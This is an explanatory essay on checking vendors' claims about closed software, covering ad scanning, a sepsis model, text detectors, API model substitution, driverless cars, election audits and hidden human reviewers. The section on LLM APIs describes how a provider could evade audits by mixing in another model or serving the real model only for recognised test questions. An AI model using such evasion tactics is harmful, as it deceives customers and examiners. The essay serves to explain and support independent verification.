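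An honest count of scam ads in one country can miss ads that have moved to others. When Taiwan required verification, Meta found in tests that scam ads there declined, but its systems showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries instead. Taiwan's digital ministry, which now scans ads with its own AI system, told Reuters that investment scam ads had fallen by 96%. That figure may be right for Taiwan, but it doesn't cover the countries where the redirected ads appeared.

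On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Europeans from scam ads. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to millions of deceptive ads that people in the EU had seen billions of times. Impressions measure harm better than search results do, because they give more weight to an ad that reaches a million people than to one that reaches ten. Meta can still contest the finding.

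### A sepsis warning in one hospital

A vendor's accuracy figure can also be wrong for users even when no one has gamed a test. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although Epic had published little about how well it worked.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They did not need Epic's code, because their hospital already had the model's scores and records of what later happened to the patients. The study covered 27,697 people and 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of these stays, about 7%.

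The usual measure for such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63.

At the alert level the hospital used, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so doctors had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, about two thirds of the total. Epic objected that a hospital should tune the alert level to its own patients. Tuning can trade missed cases for false alarms, but it does not change the AUC, which covers all possible alert levels.

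Part of the gap probably came from different definitions. Epic had defined the start of sepsis partly by when doctors began treating it. A model can score well under that definition by picking up signs that a doctor is already worried, such as an order for a blood test. A later Michigan study, published in 2024, measured this effect. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and about the level of guessing when they also excluded scores from after doctors had begun to suspect it.

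Epic overhauled the model in 2022. It adopted a more standard definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on doctors' orders, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before use. Local training may well improve the predictions, but it also gives hospitals with the same product different models. A hospital in Texas would then learn little from Michigan's results and would have to run its own test.

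### A detector of AI-written text

Workado, an American company, advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose writing. According to the commission, the model behind the tool had been trained mainly on academic text, but Workado had sold the tool for use on blog posts and many other kinds of writing.

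Workado settled, and the commission made its order final that August. The company may not advertise an accuracy figure again without reliable evidence for it. No court ruled on the two percentages, but they could both be correct if they came from different kinds of text, since a detector can do well on scientific abstracts and still do little better than chance on a student's blog.

A single accuracy percentage can mislead even when the test uses the right kind of text. If people wrote 98 of every 100 texts in a test, a program that always answered "human" would be 98% accurate without detecting any AI text. A teacher needs separate figures for how often the tool wrongly flags an honest student's work and how often it misses AI text.

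Workado's claim was easy to check because the examiner could assemble her own test material and know the right answer for every essay. She could ask an AI to write 500 essays and collect 500 more written before such systems existed.

### Which AI model is answering

Customers who pay for an AI model over the internet find it harder to check what they received. The provider might run a smaller model under the advertised name, or store the weights less precisely to save money. Either can change the answers without making any single answer look wrong.

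Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone with suitable computers can run the originals and compare them with the versions that vendors offer. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the published weights.

Models choose their words partly at random, so two different answers to the same question prove nothing. The test instead sends each question many times to the service and to the original, then compares the two collections of answers. It measures the difference as

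D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

Here A is the collection of answers from the original, and B is the collection from the service. S is the average similarity between two answers, taken either from different collections or from the same one. The researchers measured similarity by counting the positions at which the two texts matched. If both collections come from the same model, an answer resembles the other collection as much as its own, so D is close to zero.

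Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". The original outputs yes 60% of the time and the service 80%. Two answers from the original match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and two from the service with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. One from each matches with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. D is therefore 0.52 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. To check whether chance alone could explain this difference, the examiner can compare the original with itself many times and see how large D gets.

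The test typically caught an altered model about 77% of the time when it used an average of ten answers per question. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, it would flag one or two of 31 services that all ran the model as advertised, so chance does not explain the eleven it flagged. Some of those may have had a bug or different settings rather than a cheaper model. In either case, customers did not get the advertised model's behaviour, and only the provider could explain why.

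A dishonest provider can make the difference much smaller by sending only some requests to the other model. If it sends one in ten, D falls to a hundredth of its former value, and the examiner needs roughly a hundred times as many answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), by Will Cai and colleagues, found that tests based on text alone have difficulty detecting this kind of mixing and small losses of precision. The provider could also use the genuine model only for test questions it recognises. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a method that avoids repeating questions, which makes the examiner harder to spot.

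Resellers seem to be a bigger problem. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow" services, which sell unofficial access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often to people in countries where the official service is unavailable. The researchers found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services. They tested three of the services in detail, and nearly 46% of the model identity checks failed. Some of the papers may therefore report results for a model their authors never used.

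That comparison used the official service as its reference because OpenAI and Google do not publish these models' weights. A customer who doubts the official service has no original to compare it with and can only watch for changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows how to do this cheaply, using the probabilities that some services report for each possible next word. One word of output per request is enough to detect even a tiny amount of retraining. This method can show that a model has changed since last month, but not whether last month's model was the one advertised.

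### Waymo's crashes

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, publishes its own safety figures. In its latest analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, Waymo found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

Waymo has an incentive to report good safety figures, but it does not control all the evidence. Since 2021, US regulators have required operators of driverless cars to report crashes, and have published the reports. Many crashes also involve another driver, a police officer or an insurer, who might notice if a report were missing. Waymo also can't behave differently when it is being measured, because every mile on a public road counts.

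The number of miles comes largely from Waymo, although California collects its own reports. Estimating the human crash rate requires more judgement, because police never hear about many minor crashes between human drivers, while Waymo has to report even small ones. Waymo's earlier analyses corrected for this by raising the human rate, based on a government estimate that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. If the 2026 analysis did the same, removing the correction would reduce the 82% to about 74%. Waymo's advantage would remain under any plausible correction, though critics can dispute which one is right.

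Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to compare injuries, but too few for a firm conclusion about deaths. Crashes involving American drivers kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles, which would mean about three deaths over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as average, they would still have about a 5% chance of no deaths over that distance.

### What a measurement needs

Each of these measurements depended on an outcome that someone other than the vendor could observe, such as exhaust gas, a sick patient or a dented car. The examiners also needed another source for the correct answer. The Michigan researchers had medical records, and the testers of Llama services had Meta's published weights. Finally, the examiners needed enough cases to distinguish the result from chance.

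Users can't check a vendor's promise that it never copies their data. They can't see copies on its servers, and only its own logs would record how many there are. Checking a sample of messages also couldn't prove that the vendor never copies any. Even if an examiner could somehow trace 3,000 randomly chosen messages and found none copied, she could conclude with 95% confidence only that the vendor copies fewer than about one in a thousand. On a service that carries a billion messages a day, that could still mean almost a million copies daily.

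## Checking the result instead of the software: election audits

Almost all American election officials count votes by computer, using closed software that they cannot fully check. In the early 2000s, many states bought touchscreen machines that kept votes only in electronic memory. If a machine recorded a vote for the wrong candidate, no other record showed the voter's choice, so a recount could only repeat the machine's figures. Most states have since gone back to paper ballots, which let officials check who won without knowing whether the software works.

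### Software independence

Rivest and Wack (2006) named the idea in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*. Under their definition, elections run on software-independent equipment if a bug or alteration that nobody has noticed in the program can never switch the winner without leaving evidence that people could find. A system fails this test if an adversary who can secretly replace any of its software could change the winner without fear of detection. Paperless touchscreens fail, while a scanner that reads hand-marked ballots passes because people can still count the ballots themselves.

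The alternative is to prove that the software is correct, which Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, considered effectively impossible for programs of this size. Officials can test machines on election day, but a malicious program might recognise the test, as Volkswagen's did, or an accomplice might signal to it. They can confirm that a machine runs the certified version, but that version may have errors. Rivest's maxim was "Verify the election results, not the voting system". If the paper record confirms the winner, officials can establish who won this election without knowing whether the code does what the vendor says or whether the machines ran the approved copy.

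Rivest called a voting system strongly software-independent if officials can detect an error in the outcome and also correct it without holding the election again. Paper ballots allow this because a hand count can replace the machine's result.

### The steps of a risk-limiting audit

Counting every ballot by hand is expensive, so statisticians developed the risk-limiting audit, which checks a random sample and moves to a full hand count only when the sample leaves too much doubt. Appel and Stark (2020) describe what it requires in *Evidence-Based Elections*. The version that compares individual ballots works as follows.

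1. Voters mark paper ballots, or check ballots that a machine has printed for them.
2. Officials confirm that the paper is complete and that nobody has tampered with it. They account for every used, spoiled and blank ballot, check the numbered seals on the boxes and review who had access. They also list how many ballots each box holds, without relying on the voting system for the numbers.
3. Officials commit to the machine's reading of each ballot, and anyone can check that these readings add up to the announced result.
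4. Only then do they choose the sample. In Georgia this November, state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice to produce the starting number, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). A published program turns such a number into a list of ballots, so anyone can repeat the selection.
5. People find those ballots, read them and compare each one with the machine's reading.
6. If the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, the audit stops. Otherwise officials draw more ballots, and if the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count all the ballots by hand. That count then decides the winner.

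The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. Meta could clean up the searches it expected regulators to make, but a hacked scanner can't miscount only the ballots outside the sample, because nobody has drawn the sample yet.

The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. The course notes *Auditing Elections* define an outcome as wrong if a full hand count of the paper would find a different winner. With a risk limit of 5%, an audit of a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full count. This doesn't mean that a result that passes the audit has a 5% chance of being wrong. The audit can't overturn a correct result, because it changes the result only if a full count finds a different winner.

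### How many ballots to check

The sample size depends on the diluted margin μ, which is the reported winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. Misreading one ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, which happens when the machine reads a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner. So if the reported winner didn't really win, the machine must have misread at least a share μ/2 of the ballots, or 5% for a reported lead of 10 points.

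The chance that n randomly chosen ballots include none of these is at most (1 − μ/2)^n. To bring this down to 5%, the audit needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − μ/2)

For a margin of 10 points, the formula gives −2.996 ÷ −0.0513 = 58.4, so 59 ballots without a discrepancy are enough. For a margin of 1 point, it gives −2.996 ÷ −0.00501 = 597.6, or 598 ballots. A margin one tenth as large needs about ten times as many ballots. The size of the electorate does not appear in the formula, so a state needs about the same sample as a town at the same margin.

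In practice auditors use a slightly larger sample. Under the simple formula, one sampled ballot marked for the loser but recorded for the winner would force a full hand count of the state, even if an official had just pulled the wrong ballot from the box. *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* gives a version that replaces μ/2 with μ/(2γ), where γ is 1.03905. This raises the two samples to 61 and 622. One such mismatch then increases the sample for a 1-point race from 622 to 1,302, rather than forcing a full count. Appel and Stark use a simpler rule, 7 divided by the diluted margin, which gives 70 and 700.

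Older equipment often can't link a paper ballot to the machine's reading of it. Officials can then use ballot polling, in which they look only at the votes on a random sample of paper ballots and stop once the reported winner is far enough ahead in that sample. This method requires much less of the equipment, but halving the margin roughly quadruples the sample needed. The table compares both methods at a 5% risk limit, assuming a two-candidate race and no discrepancies.

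| Margin | Smallest share of ballots misread if the winner is wrong | Ballots to compare | Ballots to poll, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5% | 61 | about 600 |
| 1 point | 0.5% | 622 | about 60,000 |
| 0.3 points | 0.15% | 2,074 | about 670,000 |

Appel and Stark estimate that finding a ballot and writing down its votes takes about two minutes. Two people could compare 622 ballots in about a day and a half, though in a statewide race those ballots would be in storerooms across the state.

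### Georgia's hand count and later audits

In November 2020, Georgia's machine count showed Joe Biden beating Donald Trump by about 0.3 percentage points. The state had planned to audit a sample of ballots, but according to Carter Center observers, the margin was so narrow that retrieving the sample would have been more work than counting every ballot. Teams in all 159 counties therefore sorted and counted just over 5 million ballots by hand, in 41,881 batches.

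Georgia's hand count gave Biden 2,475,141 votes and Trump 2,462,857, a lead of 12,284. The *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) by VotingWorks, a non-profit that assisted the state, puts the difference between the hand and machine totals at 0.1053%, or roughly 5,300 votes. Earlier research had suggested that human error alone could produce a difference of 1 to 1.5%. Most of the differences cancelled out, so the lead changed by only 0.0099%, or about 500 votes.

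The count also exposed mistakes outside the software, which even a complete review of the vendor's code would not have found. Some counties had failed to upload memory cards holding votes, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Historic First Statewide Audit of Paper Ballots Upholds Result of Presidential Race* (2020). They added the missing votes and certified their results again.

Georgia now audits samples, but it compares whole batches with the machine's subtotals, which takes far more counting than comparing single ballots. Its 2022 audit covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, while Stark (2023) calculated that a method he developed would have needed about 1,300. In November 2026 the state audited 20 contests at a 5% risk limit, examining 1,050,204 ballots in 600 batches. Auditors checked some ballots for more than one contest, so they made 1.5 million readings, of which 99.98%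 matched, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026).

Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit the same month, under a 2021 law. The 12-point margin in its Senate race was wide enough that comparing about 50 ballots could confirm the winner. According to Texas officials, 16 states already use such audits (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*).

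### Whether voters check what the machine prints

Georgia's hand count was strong evidence that the scanners had counted the paper ballots correctly, but it could not show that the ballots had been printed correctly. The state's polling places used ballot-marking devices, touchscreens that print a paper ballot for the voter to check and put in a scanner. If a hacked device printed the wrong name and the voter didn't notice, the scanner and the hand count would both count the wrong vote.

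In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested how often voters notice that a machine has changed their printed ballot. They set up mock polling places in two libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where 241 participants used real voting machines altered to change one contest on every printout. Among those who voted without reminders or other help, 40% looked over the printout and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. In a real election in Tennessee in 2018, observers found that 47% of voters did not look at their printed ballots. The rest spent an average of 3.9 seconds looking at ballots with 18 contests.

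Suppose the true margin is 1 point and a polling place has 1,000 voters. To erase the lead there, an attacker must swap five votes that voters don't correct. If voters correct 6.6% of misprints, she must alter about 5.4 ballots on average, and poll workers hear about 0.35 complaints, or roughly one for every three polling places. If voters correct 80%, she must alter 25 ballots and poll workers hear 20 complaints, which someone would probably investigate.

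Even a voter who notices the wrong name on her printout can't prove that the machine made the error, because only she knows which name she touched. Officials can give her a new ballot, but Appel and Stark argue that it would be irresponsible to rerun an election because a few voters complained. They conclude that audits should rely on hand-marked ballots. Rivest had counted ballot-marking devices as software-independent because he assumed that enough voters would check the printout. He added that if they didn't, voters might need more education.

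The main reply is that voters can check their printouts if someone gets them to. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) required participants to compare their printouts with the list of candidates they had voted from. Participants made only four errors in 1,440 contests, an accuracy of 99.8%. That total includes contests the researchers had not altered, so the detection rate may have been somewhat lower, but it was clearly far above 6.6%. However, the study measured what voters can do when instructed to check, not what they do when they are in a hurry to leave. An earlier paper, *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (2020), concluded that most voters can detect changes but most don't check.

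Procedures can partly solve this problem. In the Michigan experiment, spoken reminders raised the average reporting rate to 14%. Adding a written list of candidates raised it to 73% among participants who voted according to the list, but many real voters don't bring one. *On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) proposes "live auditing", in which officials test the devices during voting, and also suggests watching for unusual numbers of spoiled ballots. These checks could reveal a hacked device, but not what earlier voters had chosen on it.

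Ballot-marking devices help people who cannot mark paper by hand or who need another language. Bernhard and colleagues recommend hand-marked ballots as the safest choice until someone shows that voters reliably check printouts in real elections. If only the voters who need the devices use them, an attacker has far fewer ballots to alter.

### Medical alerts, filters and privacy promises

Hand-marked ballots work as evidence because voters know their own choices and write them down before any software handles them. Officials keep the paper out of the vendor's hands, and people can read it with little disagreement. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate election, only about one vote in 10,000 was too ambiguous for the state's board to interpret. Officials can also commit to the machine's results before choosing a sample of ballots to check, and count all the ballots by hand if the sample raises doubts.

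Medical alerts meet some of these conditions. A hospital can learn from its own records which patients developed sepsis, then check a random sample of those cases. If a warning model caught all 59 cases in a sample, the hospital could rule out a miss rate of 5% or more, with the same 5% risk of error as in an election audit. At Michigan, where Epic's model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, a sample of three would have had a 96% chance of including a miss.

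A patient's chart is less independent of the software than a ballot is, however. A doctor who treats a patient early because of an alert may prevent the sepsis, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. Doctors also disagree about when sepsis begins. A recount can put the right candidate in office, but a chart review comes too late for the patient the model missed and can only help the hospital decide whether to keep using the model.

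A content filter's wrongly blocked messages are easier to check than the ones it wrongly delivered, because people can read a sample of what it blocked. Wrongly delivered messages are rare and therefore harder to find. If one delivered message in 10,000 is a scam, an examiner needs about 30,000 random messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. On a private messaging service, someone would have to read those users' messages. Reviewers may also disagree about which messages are scams. The vendor often holds both the messages and the list an examiner would sample from, as if a voting-machine company stored the ballots and counted the ballot boxes.

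A vendor's promise never to copy users' data can't be checked against anything like a paper ballot, because only the vendor's own logs would record the copies. Appel and Stark write that relying on a voting system's own electronic records "amounts to asking a defendant whether the defendant is guilty". Even in an election, a scanner that secretly stored an image of every ballot, with the time each voter fed it in, would pass a risk-limiting audit as long as it counted the votes correctly.

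## The people behind the software: reviewers, list keepers and remote operators

Users can't watch the people who work behind closed software, who are often in another country and work for a different company than the vendor. Reviewers decide whether a flagged photo breaks the rules. List keepers choose the images that a filter looks for. Contractors listen to recordings or label video to help engineers improve a model. Remote operators step in when the automation fails, and some do the whole job themselves.

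An examiner who had all the code would learn only where these people come in. She could see that the program puts a flagged photo in a queue, what a reviewer's screen shows next to it and what each button does, but not how long the reviewer looks at the photo or whether his manager has told him to hurry. A vendor can also replace its reviewers or rewrite their instructions without changing the software. A promise of human review, like the one Apple made for its photo scanner, therefore needs evidence beyond the code. Much of what the public knows about this work came from workers who talked, users who lost something and investigators who could demand documents.

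### Contractors who listened and watched

In July 2019 a contractor told The Guardian that he and his colleagues regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex in recordings from Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Their job, called grading, was to judge whether the owner had meant to wake Siri and whether its answer was suitable. Siri sometimes woke by mistake, and the sound of a zipper could trigger it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019).

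No test of the phone would have exposed the graders. Siri was known to send audio to Apple's servers, and the traffic looks the same whether or not a person later listens to the audio. Apple's privacy documents for consumers did not explicitly mention human review.

Apple soon confirmed that contractors heard a small portion of recordings, Landi reported in *Apple contractors hear some user interactions with Siri* (2019). This was under 1% of daily activations, and many clips lasted only a few seconds, according to Engadget's *Apple contractors frequently hear sensitive info in Siri recordings* (2019). If people woke Siri a billion times a day, even a tenth of 1% would be a million recordings. The recordings did not carry the user's Apple ID, Silicon Republic reported, though some came with contacts and locations that might identify a person. Apple suspended the grading within a week. At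 the end of August it apologised for not "fully living up to our high ideals" and changed its use of outside contractors, according to Reisinger's *Apple Opts Out of Saving Siri Recordings by Default* (2019).

Siri users sued the same year, alleging that Apple had recorded them when they had not called on Siri. Some suspected that advertisers had then used what they said. Axios' *Apple reaches $95 million settlement in Siri lawsuit. What to know* (2025) quotes Apple's denial of "any and all alleged wrongdoing and liability". Apple specifically denied ever selling Siri data or using it for marketing profiles. A judge approved the settlement in October 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025). The judge had to decide whether the deal was fair to the users, not whether Apple did what they alleged, so the advertising claim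 is still only an allegation, although Apple has admitted that contractors listened.

A similar story came out in February 2026 about Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. Workers in Nairobi at Sama, an outsourcing company that labelled data for Meta, told two Swedish newspapers that they had seen wearers' footage of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. One worker said of the people filmed, "I don't think they know," as quoted by Business Standard (2026).

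Meta admitted that contractors sometimes review what people share with its AI assistant, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, and its terms mention human review. But UploadVR explains that an update made Meta's glasses quicker to take a picture in response to a spoken question, so if they wrongly detect their wake phrase, they can send Meta an image nobody meant to take. Meta also said it blurs faces, but workers said the blurring often failed, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

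Britain's data regulator wrote to Meta, and Kenya's opened an investigation. A US lawsuit challenges Meta's claim that the glasses were designed for privacy, and now also covers bystanders, who never agreed to any terms (Fortune, 2026). None of these steps is a finding of wrongdoing. Meta has admitted the practice, but the details of what the workers saw still depend on their own accounts.

Some vendors tell buyers in advance that people may operate a product remotely. When the robotics company 1X began taking orders for its Neo home robot in October 2025, it said that a remote operator could take over chores the robot had not learned, seeing the home through the robot's cameras. Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* reported that an operator controlled everything she saw Neo do. Buyers still had to take 1X's word that nobody would connect without the owner's approval.

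### Automation that was mostly people

Albert Saniger founded Nate, a shopping app marketed as using AI to complete purchases on any retail website with a single tap. In April 2025 prosecutors charged him with fraud. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that he raised more than $40 million while the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Prosecutors say that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines typed in the orders, and that Saniger told staff to keep the rate secret, restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it and called the figures a trade secret. Saniger pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

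The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2022, before the indictment, that Nate used human labour instead of AI (Fortune, 2025). Customers had little reason to suspect this, since the right shoes look the same whether a person or software orders them. According to a passage of the indictment quoted by PhilSTAR L!fe, a natural disaster in the Philippines in October 2021 created a backlog of purchases, and Saniger had an employee set up a backup call centre in Romania. The backlog was a clue that people were placing the orders, because the disaster would not have delayed software running in a distant data centre.

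The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated Presto, which sold an AI system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants, and Presto settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of Presto's own technology turned speech into text, and workers abroad then entered every order. A later version still needed a worker about 70% of the time, while Presto told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%.

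Presto had counted only interventions by restaurant staff. By that definition, 95% of orders could be free of intervention even if people elsewhere had helped with every one, and Presto's executives knew this. One complained in January 2023 that the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Gizmodo noticed that by the end of that year the company had changed its wording from orders taken without "any human intervention" to orders taken without "any restaurant staff intervention". Presto had also published a supplier's figures without verifying them or knowing in detail how much human help they involved, so it knew little more about that than its investors did.

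A claim of automation can be true even when people help remotely. In November 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Cruise, a driverless taxi company, had about 1.5 workers per car and that staff stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive replied that its cars received remote help 2 to 4% of the time. Both could be right, because most of the workers in the *Times* figure did other jobs. The company said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, which is too few to drive them all. If each car needed help 3% of the time, 20 cars would keep an assistant busy for 60% of a shift.

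### A wrong flag that people confirmed

The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes a San Francisco father it calls Mark. In February 2021 he photographed his toddler's swollen penis, and his wife sent the pictures to their health provider at a nurse's request. His phone also backed them up to Google, where an AI model built to recognise new images of child abuse flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. The police obtained everything in his Google account and concluded that "no crime occurred". Mark sent Google the police report, but the company refused to restore his account.

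The story became public because Mark told it to a reporter, who found a second father, in Houston, with almost the same experience. Police cleared the second man too, and he also lost his account.

After software flagged both men's photos, human moderators judged that they broke Google's rules, according to a follow-up article quoted in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*. The reporter saw Mark's pictures and found the decision to flag them understandable, since they were explicit photos of a child's genitals.

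The reviewers could see the photos, and Google had consulted paediatricians to help reviewers recognise medical conditions. According to Google's head of child safety operations, the reviewers saw no rash or redness. They then searched the account and found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Mark thought he had probably filmed on a family morning. The reviewers could not see why he had taken the photos. His wife had sent them from her own iPhone through the health provider's messaging system, which was outside Google.

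Missing context can't be the whole explanation, though. The police started from the same Google account and reached the opposite conclusion. Google stood by its decision even though its employees had looked through Mark's entire photo collection, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

### Who decides what goes on the list

A mistaken confirmation can affect more than one account. NCMEC's staff add new abuse images to the hash database that they share with technology companies, and NCMEC counted both fathers' sons among its potential new victims. There is no public evidence that the pictures were added to the database. If they had been, a filter that later flagged a copy would have been working correctly, because the picture would have matched its hash. Mark's wife deleted the photos from her iPhone in case Apple flagged her as well.

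Google says that it has independent processes for checking its hash database, and that it shares millions of hashes with NCMEC's. It does not say who does the checking. NCMEC hired an outside company, Concentrix, to audit its own list in 2023, and reported that 99.99% of the images and videos reviewed met the US legal definition. The audit is strong evidence that the list is not full of political images or holiday photos, but weaker evidence about pictures like Mark's, because an auditor who sees an image without its history faces the same difficulty as Google's reviewers.

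Outsiders have occasionally discovered a list keeper's decision by accident. In December 2008 Britain's Internet Watch Foundation put a Wikipedia page on its secret blocking list because it included a 1976 album cover showing a naked girl. To apply the block, internet providers sent their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a handful of machines. Large numbers of readers then appeared to Wikipedia to share a few addresses, and many people in Britain could not edit. They soon worked out why, and the foundation removed the page from its list after four days, citing the picture's age and wide availability. A bad entry on a list of photo fingerprints would cause no such disruption, so users would have nothing to investigate.

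### Whether reviewers correct the machine

Mark's case can't show whether the reviewers deferred to the software, because they might have judged the photos the same way without a flag. In an experiment, researchers know which of the machine's answers are wrong.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that showed them when to act. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% of the time for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed the advice 65% of the time.

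Training helps, but less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 80% | 20% |
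| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Most experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists were choosing a category on a scale of suspicion, so not every error would have meant a missed cancer. The effect was smaller in Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), which pooled medical studies and found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a real child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its staff saw a computer's risk score for each family, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's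 records, whereas a reviewer who sees only a photograph has much less information to check the software's result against.

Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for a tool. The searchers missed it 7% of the time when half the pictures contained one, and 30% of the time when one in a hundred did. Looking for a tool is simpler than judging a photograph, but a reviewer may well get into the habit of agreeing with the software when 99% of its flags are correct.

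### Error rates that depend on the reviewers

Companies that scan messages in the EU report their own error rates. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) collects these rates and notes that the companies calculated them differently. Yubo, in the table below, is a social app.

| Company | What it counted as an error | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
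| Google (known images) | A flag that a reviewer did not confirm | 18 of 1,576 (1.14%) | 10 of 1,834 (0.54%) |
| Yubo (new images and grooming) | A flag on which moderators took no action | 20% | 13% |
| Meta | An action reversed after an appeal | 11,600 of 3.6 million (0.32%) | 1,800 of 1.5 million (0.12%) |

Google and Yubo used similar methods, though Yubo had the harder task of detecting new images and grooming. Both methods count the reviewer's decision as correct, so the flag on a photo like Mark's would count as a success because the reviewer confirmed it.

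How much this matters depends on the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch. Call that share s, and let R be the number of flags they reject. If they never reject a correct flag, then

wrongly confirmed flags = R × (1 − s) ÷ s

Google's reviewers rejected 18 flags in 2023. If they caught 90% of the wrong flags, they wrongly confirmed two. If they did as badly as the least experienced radiologists and caught 20%, they wrongly confirmed 72. They probably did much better than that, since comparing a photo with a known image is easier than reading a scan, but the published figure of 1.14% would be the same either way.

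A vendor could measure s by slipping falsely flagged innocent pictures into the queue and counting how many the reviewers clear. American airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. The result would be misleading if the vendor chose easy pictures or let reviewers learn to spot the test ones. Outsiders can hardly run this test, because anyone who uploaded such pictures would risk the treatment Mark got.

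Rechecking a random sample of old cases avoids the problem of artificial pictures. An independent reviewer would decide each case again without seeing the software's score or the first reviewer's verdict. This would expose careless reviewing and some deference to the software, but it would miss errors that come from facts outside the file. Few people could legally recheck cases involving abuse images, and the vendor would have to provide a complete list of cases to sample from.

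### Records of time and staff

A person cannot properly review a case in one second. In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained internal records of a system that picked out claims for doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, to reject. Over two months the doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the story and said the system sped up payment for routine tests.

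A headcount alone can disprove a claim about human review. Suppose a vendor says that a person spends 30 seconds looking at each of the million flags its software raises every day. That takes about 8,300 hours of work, or more than 1,000 people on eight-hour shifts, so a vendor with 200 reviewers is not doing it. Having enough reviewers proves much less, because a tired reviewer can look at a photo for a full minute and still accept the software's suggestion.

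### What appeals reveal

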